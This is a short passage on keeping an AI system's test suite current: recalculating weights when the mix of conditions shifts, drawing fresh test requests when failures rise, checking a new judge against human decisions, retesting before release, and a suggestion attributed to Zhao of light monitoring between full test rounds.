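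If only the mix of conditions has changed, the company can calculate new weights and add tests for conditions with few samples. If failures have increased within a condition, it should draw new test requests from current use. A new use needs its own tests, and the company has to check a new judge against human decisions. After a change to the system, it should retest every condition before release. Zhao suggests light monitoring between full rounds of testing, with another full round after any major change, so that small updates don't each require the expense of a full round.
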